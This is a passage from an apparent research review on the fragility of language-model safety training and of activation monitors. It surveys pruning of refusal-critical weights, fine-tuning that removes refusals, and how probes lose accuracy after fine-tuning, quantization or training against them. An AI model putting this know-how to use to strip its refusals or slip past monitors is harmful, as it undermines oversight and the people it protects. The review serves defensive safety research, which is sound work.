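Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's activation at the start of the reply from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. This removed 96.9% of the difference in how strongly the two models favoured first words that begin a refusal. But a model computes its scores for the next word from that activation alone, so the copy would remove nearly all of the difference wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

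### Safety-critical weights

The best-known evidence that safety occupies a small part of a model comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored every weight in Llama 2 7B and 13B by

I(Wᵢⱼ) = average of |Wᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ|

where L is the model's loss on a given reply. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They computed it once on refusals and once on ordinary answers, and selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

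Removing less than 3% of the weights in this way eliminated nearly all refusals in the 7B model, while its average accuracy on six general tasks fell from 58% to just over 50%. Guessing gives about 37.5% on these tasks, so the removal harmed general ability more than those figures suggest. Wei and colleagues also tried a more selective method, in which they split each weight matrix into up to 4,096 components, known as ranks, and removed fewer than 100 of them. In one case, the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse rose from zero to 71%, while its accuracy stayed at 58%.

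When Wei and colleagues skipped the subtraction step and removed the weights with the highest safety scores, including those that also mattered for ordinary answers, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. The weights that matter most for refusal therefore seem to matter for ordinary answers too, and the 3% are what remains after excluding them.

Three percent of this model is also about 200 million weights, and the method could not have found that they were concentrated on a few of the coordinates the model writes to. It ranks weights separately within each row of a matrix. In a matrix that writes to the residual stream, each row produces one coordinate, so every coordinate supplies the same number of candidate weights. In matrices that read from the stream, the method may even hide outliers, because it removes weights that score high on both sets of replies. A weight's gradient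 is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so weights that read an outlier coordinate would tend to be among those removed.

### Freezing the important parts

Removing these weights shows that refusal depends on them, but not that fine-tuning destroys safety by changing them. If it does, freezing them during training should protect safety. Wei and colleagues therefore froze the weights with the highest safety scores in Llama 2 7B and trained the rest on Alpaca. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse afterwards.

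| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing three times as many weights as the critical 3% made almost no difference. Freezing two thirds of the model helped noticeably only when fine-tuning used ten examples. The test did not include freezing random weights, so some of that benefit may come from having fewer weights to train. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

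Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, added the missing control. In six chat models, they measured how deep in the network they had to restore the original activations to make a fine-tuned copy refuse again. They then froze every layer up to that depth (half to five sixths of the network) and repeated the fine-tuning. Training on 100 harmful examples still reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from over 90% to at most 3%.

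The position of the frozen layers still mattered. In all four models that Lee and colleagues compared, freezing the located layers preserved more refusals after training on a few harmful examples than freezing the same number of other layers. Even after 100 examples, a safety classifier rated fewer replies as unsafe when the located layers were frozen. In OLMo 2 13B, it rated 23 to 63% of replies as unsafe with the located layers frozen and 89 to 96% with other layers frozen. Many of the additional safe replies contained a warning instead of a standard refusal. The located layers evidently contribute to safety, but training can undo most refusals without changing those layers.

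A theory by Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, addresses a related puzzle. If safety depends on a few directions among billions of weights, training on an unrelated task should almost never move the model along them. Springer and colleagues argue that it initially doesn't. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and the curvature of the new task's loss can turn it towards the sensitive directions. If this happens at a rate γ, the distance moved along them grows with γt², where t is training time. The damage to safety grows with the square of that distance, multiplied by the sharpness λ of the safety loss:

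damage ∝ λ · (γt²)² = λγ²t⁴

Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove this as a lower bound for early training, in a model that starts out perfectly aligned.

The theory could explain why harmless training damages safety, but it doesn't explain the freezing results, since curvature cannot move a frozen weight. Changes to the other weights must also be able to undo refusal, for example by changing the inputs that the frozen weights receive. During fine-tuning, *RefusalGuard* (2026) instead stabilizes the parts of the activations that control refusal, and it reports substantially better safety afterwards.

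The freezing results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning removes safety behaviour by overwriting a few weights. Fine-tuning could still remove it by changing a few activations, because the unfrozen layers can alter any activation coordinate. To test this, researchers could copy the original model's activation values into a fine-tuned model at only the outlier coordinates and check whether refusal returns. Copying the same number of ordinary coordinates would provide a baseline.

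### No separate safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute that safety has its own directions. For five models from the Llama and Qwen families, they subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's and took the main directions of the difference, which earlier defences had treated as a safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the chat models on maths problems or on harmful answers, and measured how much of the resulting weight change fell in that subspace.

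The share of the change that fell inside the subspace was about the same for both kinds of training and for random subspaces of equal size. But the part inside the subspace had a larger effect than an equally large random part. It improved maths scores more after maths training and made replies more harmful after harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general, not safety in particular.

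They also tried to filter out harm by training on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removing the part of the weight change inside the supposed safety subspace. Harmfulness fell no faster than when they removed random directions, and maths performance fell faster. Another test compared the main directions of different weight changes. If safety had its own subspace, harmful training and the original safety training should share the most directions, since they affect the same behaviour in opposite ways, but their overlap was not the largest in any model.

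The results of Ponkshe and colleagues conflict less with those of Wei and colleagues than they seem to. Both studies found that the parts of a model with the most influence on safety also matter for other abilities. Wei and colleagues then excluded the shared parts and found a small set of safety-relevant parts left over, which the method of Ponkshe and colleagues was not designed to isolate.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and found that they occupy overlapping subspaces. This doesn't rule out a refusal direction. For example, if every harmful prompt had the activation (1, 0) and every harmless prompt had (−1, 0), both sets would span the same line, but the sign of the first entry would still separate them. The overlap also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, so the study leaves open whether safety behaviours depend on a few outlier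 dimensions.

### Safety in the first few words

Other explanations of the loss don't involve special weights or coordinates. Qi and colleagues propose that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Llama 2 7B began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues forced the base model, which had no safety training, to start its replies with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful replies fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%. If a model has learned little more than how to begin a refusal, it can lose its safety when fine-tuning changes those first words.

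To test this, Qi and colleagues made the first five tokens harder to change during fine-tuning. Each token's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by

w = 2σ(β · Δ)

where σ is the logistic function and Δ is the log-probability of the token in the original model minus that in the model being trained. The weight w starts at 1 and falls towards zero as the token becomes more likely than it was originally. For a token that has become 2.7 times as likely, Δ is −1. With β = 2, which they used for the second to fifth tokens, w is then 0.24. With β = 0.1, which they used after the fifth, it is 0.95.

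| Training data | Llama 2 7B, harmful replies: ordinary / constrained training | Gemma 1.1 7B: ordinary / constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% / 4.6% | 81.6% / 1.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% / 3.2% | 2.0% / 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% / 3.2% | 2.8% / 2.4% |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 3.3% / 2.0% | 2.9% / 1.7% |

The models learned the harmless tasks almost as well as before, except that Llama's maths accuracy reached 37% instead of 42%. Protecting a few output positions worked much better than freezing half the weights had in other experiments. The benefit was smaller in *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where the constraint reduced harmful replies from 27.6% to 17.6% when Llama 3 8B was trained on data that was 10% harmful.

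Guo and colleagues' results after harmless training also fit this account. Ten examples of refusals brought harmful replies back to zero. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra safety training, starting the reply with a phrase like "I'm sorry" reduced harmful replies from 60% to 2% without retraining. Much of what produces refusals evidently survives fine-tuning.

How shallow safety training is depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe tokens more strongly throughout the reply. At token positions 20 to 100, the paper's measure of suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged across three models.

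### Refusals as unusual outputs

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* attributes the fragility of safety training to the text of the refusals. Its "outlier" is an unusual kind of output, not an activation coordinate. The hypothesis is that formulaic refusals are unlikely under the model's normal use of language and hardly depend on the request, so the model learns and loses them quickly.

In the study, researchers computed the gradient that different replies to the same four harmful prompts would produce in the output layer of Llama 3 8B. The gradient's norm was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, 26.2 for a fixed refusal with an explanation and 7.3 for natural replies written for each prompt. Training on a stock refusal would thus change this layer about as strongly as training on an unrelated sentence. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects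 of reply length, relevance to the prompt and familiar wording. The gradients also concern learning a refusal, so they don't measure how easily a model forgets one.

The retention experiments are more direct. The researchers trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests, using different safe replies to the harmful ones, and then on 10,000 more harmless examples. The table gives the rate of harmful replies before and after the second step and, in brackets, the share of safe replies kept, calculated from these rates.

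| Model | Fixed refusals | A chat model's usual replies | Explanations of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% → 74.8% (50%) | 46.5% → 63.8% (68%) | 28.8% → 58.7% (58%) |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% → 86.5% (18%) | 18.3% → 73.2% (33%) | 10.5% → 70.1% (33%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% → 79.8% (35%) | 37.7% → 68.7% (50%) | 35.1% → 60.6% (61%) |

Models trained on explanations gave the fewest harmful replies at both stages. They also kept more of their safety than models trained on fixed refusals. Compared with training on a chat model's usual replies, explanations helped Llama keep more of its safety but made Qwen lose more. Qwen still ended up safer with explanations because it started safer. All nine versions lost a large part of their safety, so the wording of refusals can explain only some of the fragility.

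Familiar wording was also an imperfect predictor of how much safety a model lost. Within each model, safety replies to which the original model assigned higher probability were associated with a smaller loss (correlations of 0.49 to 0.67), but across all models the correlation was only 0.28.

### General sensitivity to noise

Safety might also be fragile because almost any disturbance breaks it. *Aligned but Fragile* tested this in Llama 3 8B by quantizing the model or adding random noise to its weights or activations. The paper measured accuracy as the average over 11 general tasks and used two safety tests, one checking for harmful content and the other for the absence of a refusal phrase.

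| Disturbance | Perplexity | Accuracy | Harmful content | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 41.3% |
| Strongest weight noise | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 28.3% |
| Strongest activation noise | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 56.0% |

Every disturbance made the model less safe and less capable. Under the strongest activation noise, replies without a refusal phrase became 43 points more common, but harmful content became only 13 points more common, so many of the lost refusals probably became useless text or harmless answers. Rounding the weights to 4 bits did less general damage than the strongest weight noise but produced more harmful content, so the size of the disturbance does not fully explain the loss of safety. This agrees with Kaya's finding that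 the pattern of the errors matters. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of a task, so its changes resemble random noise even less than rounding errors do.

The same study ranked layers by how much noise or rounding in each one weakened safety. This ranking differed from the one based on Wei and colleagues' score. Which parts of a model count as safety-critical therefore depends on how researchers disturb them.

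Outliers could have contributed to the activation results, because the noise was proportional to the standard deviation of the activations. If one standard deviation was calculated over a whole vector, a few extreme values would increase the noise on every coordinate, much as they widen a shared rounding step. If each coordinate had its own standard deviation, extreme values in one coordinate would not affect the noise on the others.

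### Attention sinks in harmful fine-tuning

*Surgery* is the only one of these studies that directly involves something related to outliers. It concerns attention sinks, the uninformative tokens that receive most of the attention in many heads. For each head h, Liu and colleagues averaged the attention that the other tokens give to the sink. They did this for harmful requests with harmful answers and for harmful requests with refusals, and defined the sink divergence as the difference:

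d_h = (sink attention with harmful answers) − (sink attention with refusals)

About half of the heads had a positive divergence. Liu and colleagues suspected that these heads help the model learn harmful behaviour, so they added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

total loss = task loss + λ · average over heads of max(0, d_h)

They then trained three models on 1,000 examples, of which 90% were maths problems and 10% were harmful.

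| Model | Harmful replies: ordinary training / best other defence / Surgery | Maths accuracy: ordinary training / Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6% / 14.8% / 8.9% | 64.7% / 68.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3% / 9.5% / 8.2% | 77.0% / 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% / 17.2% / 11.3% | 90.7% / 89.7% |

The penalty clearly makes the models safer, and it moved more than 96% of the heads to a negative divergence. Liu and colleagues conclude that heads with positive divergence help cause harmful behaviour, but their evidence for this is weak.

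Part of the evidence is correlational. In models trained with an existing defence, raising the harmful share of the data from zero to a half increased the number of attention heads with positive divergence by 5%, from 553 to 580. The divergence compares attention over harmful answers with attention over refusals, so it may also reflect differences between the texts, such as their length.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues disabled heads after training. This could have provided causal evidence, but the paper's descriptions of the result contradict each other. According to a heading and a later summary, harmfulness fell when they disabled heads with positive divergence, but according to the sentence describing the plot, it rose.

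The penalty is an intervention, but it changes more than the sinks. Its gradient reaches weights throughout the model and favours any change that makes the model process harmful answers and refusals differently, so it may work as additional safety training, as two results suggest. With no harmful examples in the data, Llama gave harmful replies 15.1% of the time after ordinary training and 5.5% with the penalty. At a tenth of the usual learning rate, ordinary training and six other defences all gave rates of 12 to 15%, presumably close to the starting level, while Surgery gave 1.5%. Maths accuracy in that test was only 19%, compared with 48% after ordinary training. Applying the same penalty to attention on randomly chosen tokens would show whether the sink matters.

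Mao and colleagues found that sinks depend only partly on massive activations, so even a causal effect of sinks on safety would not establish that outlier coordinates matter for it. Attention heads could attend more or less to the sink while the extreme values stay the same. Measuring those values before and after training with the penalty would show whether they changed.

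## Monitoring activations when a few coordinates dominate

Developers also use activation monitors, which are small programs that read a model's activations as it runs and raise an alarm when the activations resemble those produced by harmful requests. Outlier coordinates can distort the measurements a monitor relies on, so they matter here even if refusal doesn't depend on them.

### How an activation monitor works

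The most common monitor is a linear probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a typical recipe. Researchers record activations from one layer on a few hundred labelled prompts and fit one weight per coordinate. The probe's score for a new activation x is

score = Σᵢ wᵢ · (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ + b

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of coordinate i over the training prompts. Subtracting one and dividing by the other is called standardization.

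A simpler monitor projects x onto a fixed direction, such as the refusal direction r, and raises an alarm when the projection exceeds a threshold. A third kind measures how far x is from the activations on ordinary requests. It needs no harmful examples, but it also reacts to anything else unusual.

Activation monitors add little computation because they reuse activations the model has already produced. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) contrasts them with classifiers that process the whole text with a second language model. A probe needs only one multiplication per coordinate.

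The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

### Opposite vectors with a cosine near 1

Suppose that two activations are

x = (100, 1, −1, 1, −1) and y = (100, −1, 1, −1, 1)

The two vectors have opposite values in every coordinate except the first. Their dot product is 10,000 − 4 = 9,996 and each has a squared length of 10,004, so their cosine similarity is 0.999. Without the first coordinate, it would be −1. Rogue dimensions affect cosine similarity in the same way in real models.

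Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation may not fix this. Suppose the four small coordinates have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10, dividing turns 100 into 10, and the cosine is still 0.92. If its standard deviation is only 0.5, dividing turns 100 into 200 and makes the problem worse. Subtracting the average of 100 first solves the problem in both cases, because the first coordinate becomes 0 and the cosine becomes −1.

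Directions such as r are differences between averages, so any constant part has already cancelled, and dividing by the standard deviation is the important step. For example, the directions (20, 1, −1, 1, −1) and (20, −1, 1, −1, 1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 40 and the others have 1, dividing shrinks the first entry to 0.5 and the cosine falls to −0.88.

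Standardization also affects which coordinates a probe learns to use. Training normally penalizes large weights. A coordinate with values a hundred times larger needs a weight a hundred times smaller for the same effect, so without standardization the penalty biases the probe towards large coordinates, whether or not they are informative.

But standardization makes a probe sensitive to small changes in a large coordinate that is nearly constant. If the coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a model update lowers it from 100 to 98, the probe's input shifts by four standard deviations. A monitor could therefore fail because of a small change that has nothing to do with harm.

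### Baselines that stop discriminating

Researchers often ask whether two directions are more similar than chance would explain. Directions drawn uniformly at random are a weak baseline, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. A stricter baseline, called a matched null, uses random directions with the same pattern of variation as the activations.

Reblitz-Richardson found that outlier coordinates can make a matched null useless. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 40 and the others have 1, nearly every random direction drawn for the null points along the large coordinate. The random directions then resemble one another and any other direction with a sizeable entry in that coordinate.

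The first row of the table shows how much of a random direction's length lies inside a three-dimensional subspace that separates moral from neutral text. The second row shows the cosine between directions. Both rows give the 95th percentile, which a real result would have to exceed.

| Measurement | OLMo-3 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of length inside the moral subspace | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
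| Cosine between directions | not reported | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| Effective dimension, raw → standardized | 43 → 94 | 1.0 → 39 | 1.5 → 89 |

In Qwen, two directions would need a cosine above 0.995 to count as unusually similar. Directions computed from two different moral datasets had a cosine of 0.90, which is below that threshold. Someone who compared 0.90 with the cosines of uniformly random directions, which are close to zero, would wrongly conclude that the model represents the two concepts in almost the same way.

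The last row suggests that standardization removes most of the distortion. OLMo-3 serves as a check. It has no strong outliers, and its results led to the same conclusions with and without standardization.

### When two repairs disagree

Instead of standardizing activations, researchers can remove every coordinate that accounts for more than 5% of the variance. Reblitz-Richardson tried both methods when testing whether the refusal direction lies in the moral subspace more than control directions do. The refusal direction scored higher than the controls after standardization (0.20 versus 0.10), but lower after the large coordinates were removed (0.21 versus 0.45 to 0.55).

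The two repairs therefore lead to opposite conclusions, although the score for refusal hardly changes. The same thing happened in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that neither repair can be trusted in such a case and that researchers should measure at another token or in another prompt format. Standardization can also hide real structure, because it gives a coordinate that varies meaningfully the same weight as one that hardly varies.

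Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in GPT-OSS 20B, measured while the model was reasoning, was closer to a harm direction than to the part of the moral subspace unrelated to harm, with or without standardization. The raw cosines were 0.57 and 0.22, and the standardized ones were 0.49 and 0.13. Standardization raised the ratio of the two cosines from 2.6 to 3.8, which the paper presents as a sharper reading, but the gap between them stayed at about 0.35.

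Using activations at the decision token avoids the outliers, but in OLMo-3 these activations vary along only about 15 directions. A random direction therefore has roughly √(3/14.7), or 45%, of its length in a three-dimensional subspace. Known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47 in this test, below the matched null of 0.557. Since the test fails to detect these directions, it can't show that refusal is unrelated to morality. Standardization lowered the null only to 0.52, because the null is high due to the small number of directions, not an outlier.

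### Watching a few coordinates or a whole direction

A monitor that reads only ten coordinates would be simple to describe but would save almost no computation. A probe that reads all the coordinates in a model with d = 4,096 needs about 4,000 multiplications per reading, while the model performs billions per token.

It would probably also be less accurate than a monitor that uses the full direction. Suppose activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ by r, and every coordinate has independent noise of the same size. A monitor that uses only coordinates holding a share s of r's squared length separates the two groups √s times as well as the full direction. The ten largest entries of a random direction in Gemma 2 2B would hold about 4%, so they would give a fifth of the full separation. If Gemma's one outlying entry does hold 23%, monitoring it alone would give about half the full separation.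 Real noise is correlated between coordinates, so the actual loss could be smaller or larger.

The coordinates with the highest variance are an especially poor choice to monitor, because variance along the refusal direction was unusually low in OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS. The nine coordinates that preserved most of a steering vector's effect in Llama 3.2 3B are better candidates, but a coordinate's influence on the output doesn't show how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

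What neurons respond to can be misleading, even though neurons may be easier to interpret. The 50 neurons that control whether Qwen3 4B begins its reply with words of refusal mostly affect the reply's wording, so a monitor based on them could miss a harmful request that the model answers with a warning.

### Danger recognition across quantization levels

Any monitor fitted to one version of a model could fail on a compressed copy. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) compared six models at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision. They estimated which words an activation makes the model more likely to say later. At the last token before the reply, they counted how many of the top 100 words in each layer were on a list of 170 words about refusal, risk and illegality.

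Their SafetyAUC is the probability that a dangerous prompt produces more of these words than a harmless prompt with alarming vocabulary. They used 313 dangerous and 320 harmless prompts and scored the replies separately. The 4-bit SafetyAUC values in the table follow from the published differences.

| Model | SafetyAUC, 16 → 4 bits | Harmful replies, 16 → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
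| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 0.976 → 0.979 | 34.5% → 32.9% |
| Qwen3 4B with refusal direction removed | 0.593 → 0.679 | 90.4% → 87.5% |

At 8 bits, SafetyAUC changed by at most 0.011. At 4 bits, it fell noticeably only in the smallest model. Words about complying became relatively more common on dangerous prompts in three Qwen models. No model gave more harmful replies at 4 bits, so Prosvirnin and colleagues' own behavioural results don't support their claim that this shift is the main vulnerability of quantized models.

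Models that recognize danger equally well can also differ in behaviour. The version with extra safety training recognizes danger as well as the original, but the grader rated seven times as many of its replies as harmful. Part of this gap may be a grading error, because its replies tend to call a request illegal and then offer a safe alternative.

The low score of the model without its refusal direction is also ambiguous. Prosvirnin and colleagues interpret it as a loss of danger recognition. But their word list includes refusal words, so the model may still recognize danger and no longer prepare to refuse.

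Quantization also has little effect on ordinary probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B and applied them unchanged to modified versions of the models. Quantization lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of 840 tests. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding reduced the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in Llama 3.1 8B by 4.4%.

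These results provide little evidence about what happens when compression disturbs outliers. The 8-bit method in both Duan's study and *Silent Alarm* keeps outlier features at 16 bits, and the 4-bit method they share rounds only the weights. In the most relevant test, Duan used SmoothQuant to round activations to 8 bits in Qwen2.5 7B, a model with strong outliers. This caused a large drop in one of 120 cases, but SmoothQuant protects outlier coordinates by rescaling them before rounding. None of these studies tested a probe under the kind of cache compression that made Qwen collapse.

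### Monitors after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a bigger problem for monitors. In Duan's tests, the probe's AUC dropped by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after LoRA training and in 54% after QLoRA, which trains LoRA matrices on top of a 4-bit model. About one probe in seven ended with an AUC below 0.70. Many tests used the same model and prompts with a different layer or training sample, so these percentages are less precise than they would be with the same number of independent tests.

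The damage depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, large drops occurred in 57% of tests for private information, 36% for harmfulness and 8% for what Duan calls refusal. The name "refusal" is misleading because that probe separates safe from unsafe prompts in the XSTest test set, regardless of whether the model refuses them.

This explains part of an apparent conflict with Tsatsos, who found that probes still work after much heavier training. Tsatsos also used XSTest, training probes on four base models and applying them to chat and reasoning models built from the same base. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Both studies therefore found that probes for this particular distinction are robust. Tsatsos also chose layers where the distinction was clear, while Duan averaged over six fixed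 layers.

However, the AUC can hide a failure because it measures only ranking. Suppose harmless prompts score about 0, harmful ones score about 4, and the alarm threshold is 2. If an update lowers the harmful scores to about 2, the ranking may stay nearly perfect while the monitor misses half of the harmful prompts.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found this pattern in real models. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to produce 138 versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. They applied the original models' probes to the new versions at two tokens.

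| Median result where refusal weakened | Last token of the request | Decision token |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the original separation kept | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Harmful requests missed at the old threshold | at most 3% (maximum) | 39% |

At the decision token, the AUC was still at least 0.981. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those the model went on to answer had moved furthest. Versions whose compliance had risen more retained less separation (a rank correlation of −0.87). The models evidently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but had become less likely to refuse them. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the change at the decision token causes the weaker refusal.

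These probes standardize and use every coordinate, so the study doesn't show whether outlier coordinates were involved in the shift. Repeating the study with the outlier coordinates reset to their original averages would test this.

Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor fail. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against a fixed probe moved harmful activations across the probe's threshold, so the probe no longer flagged them, but they remained separable from harmless ones.

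Monitors can be made less dependent on a model's coordinates if they describe each activation by its angles to the activations from a fixed set of example prompts. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) combined the activations from all layers and used 600 such angles to detect unsafe replies. On one dataset, this method had an AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.965 for an ordinary probe. When they transferred a probe to a different model, the AUC was 0.864. The angles are computed from raw activations, so large coordinates could still dominate them.

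### Checks before relying on a monitor

The decision token is the best place to measure refusal, because no small group of coordinates dominates there, but it is not always the best place to detect harm. On requests from new sources, Cao and colleagues' probes at the decision token flagged 97 to 99% of harmful requests, but also 47 to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. Their probes at the last token of the request flagged only 27 to 51% of the harmful requests and 1 to 6% of the harmless ones. A developer who wants to detect harm should measure at both tokens and set a separate threshold for each.

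Standardization should use means and standard deviations computed at the same token position and in the same chat format that the monitor uses, excluding attention sinks. If removing the largest coordinates instead of standardizing changes the conclusion, the measurement isn't reliable at that position.

Comparison with matched random directions also helps to interpret movement along a direction. Reblitz-Richardson gave GPT-OSS increasingly strong arguments that a harmful request was acceptable, and its activations moved steadily away from refusal. But they moved equally far along about one in five matched random directions. Without that comparison, the change would have looked specific to refusal. Probes also need to be compared with a classifier that uses only the text. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes beat such a classifier by as little as 0.03 AUC, and they flagged 29 to 42%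 of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Developers should re-test a monitor after every fine-tune, and at least spot-check it after quantization. They should check the alarm threshold as well as the AUC, and measure refusal separately, since a working monitor doesn't show that the model still refuses. General quality scores can't replace either test. In Kadadekar's audit of quantized models, each of 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure had a positive relationship in some models and a negative one in others.

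A monitor that fails after a model update may be easy to repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the original and updated models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. Applying the map restored at least half of the lost AUC, or an AUC above 0.70, in all 111 cases that needed repair.
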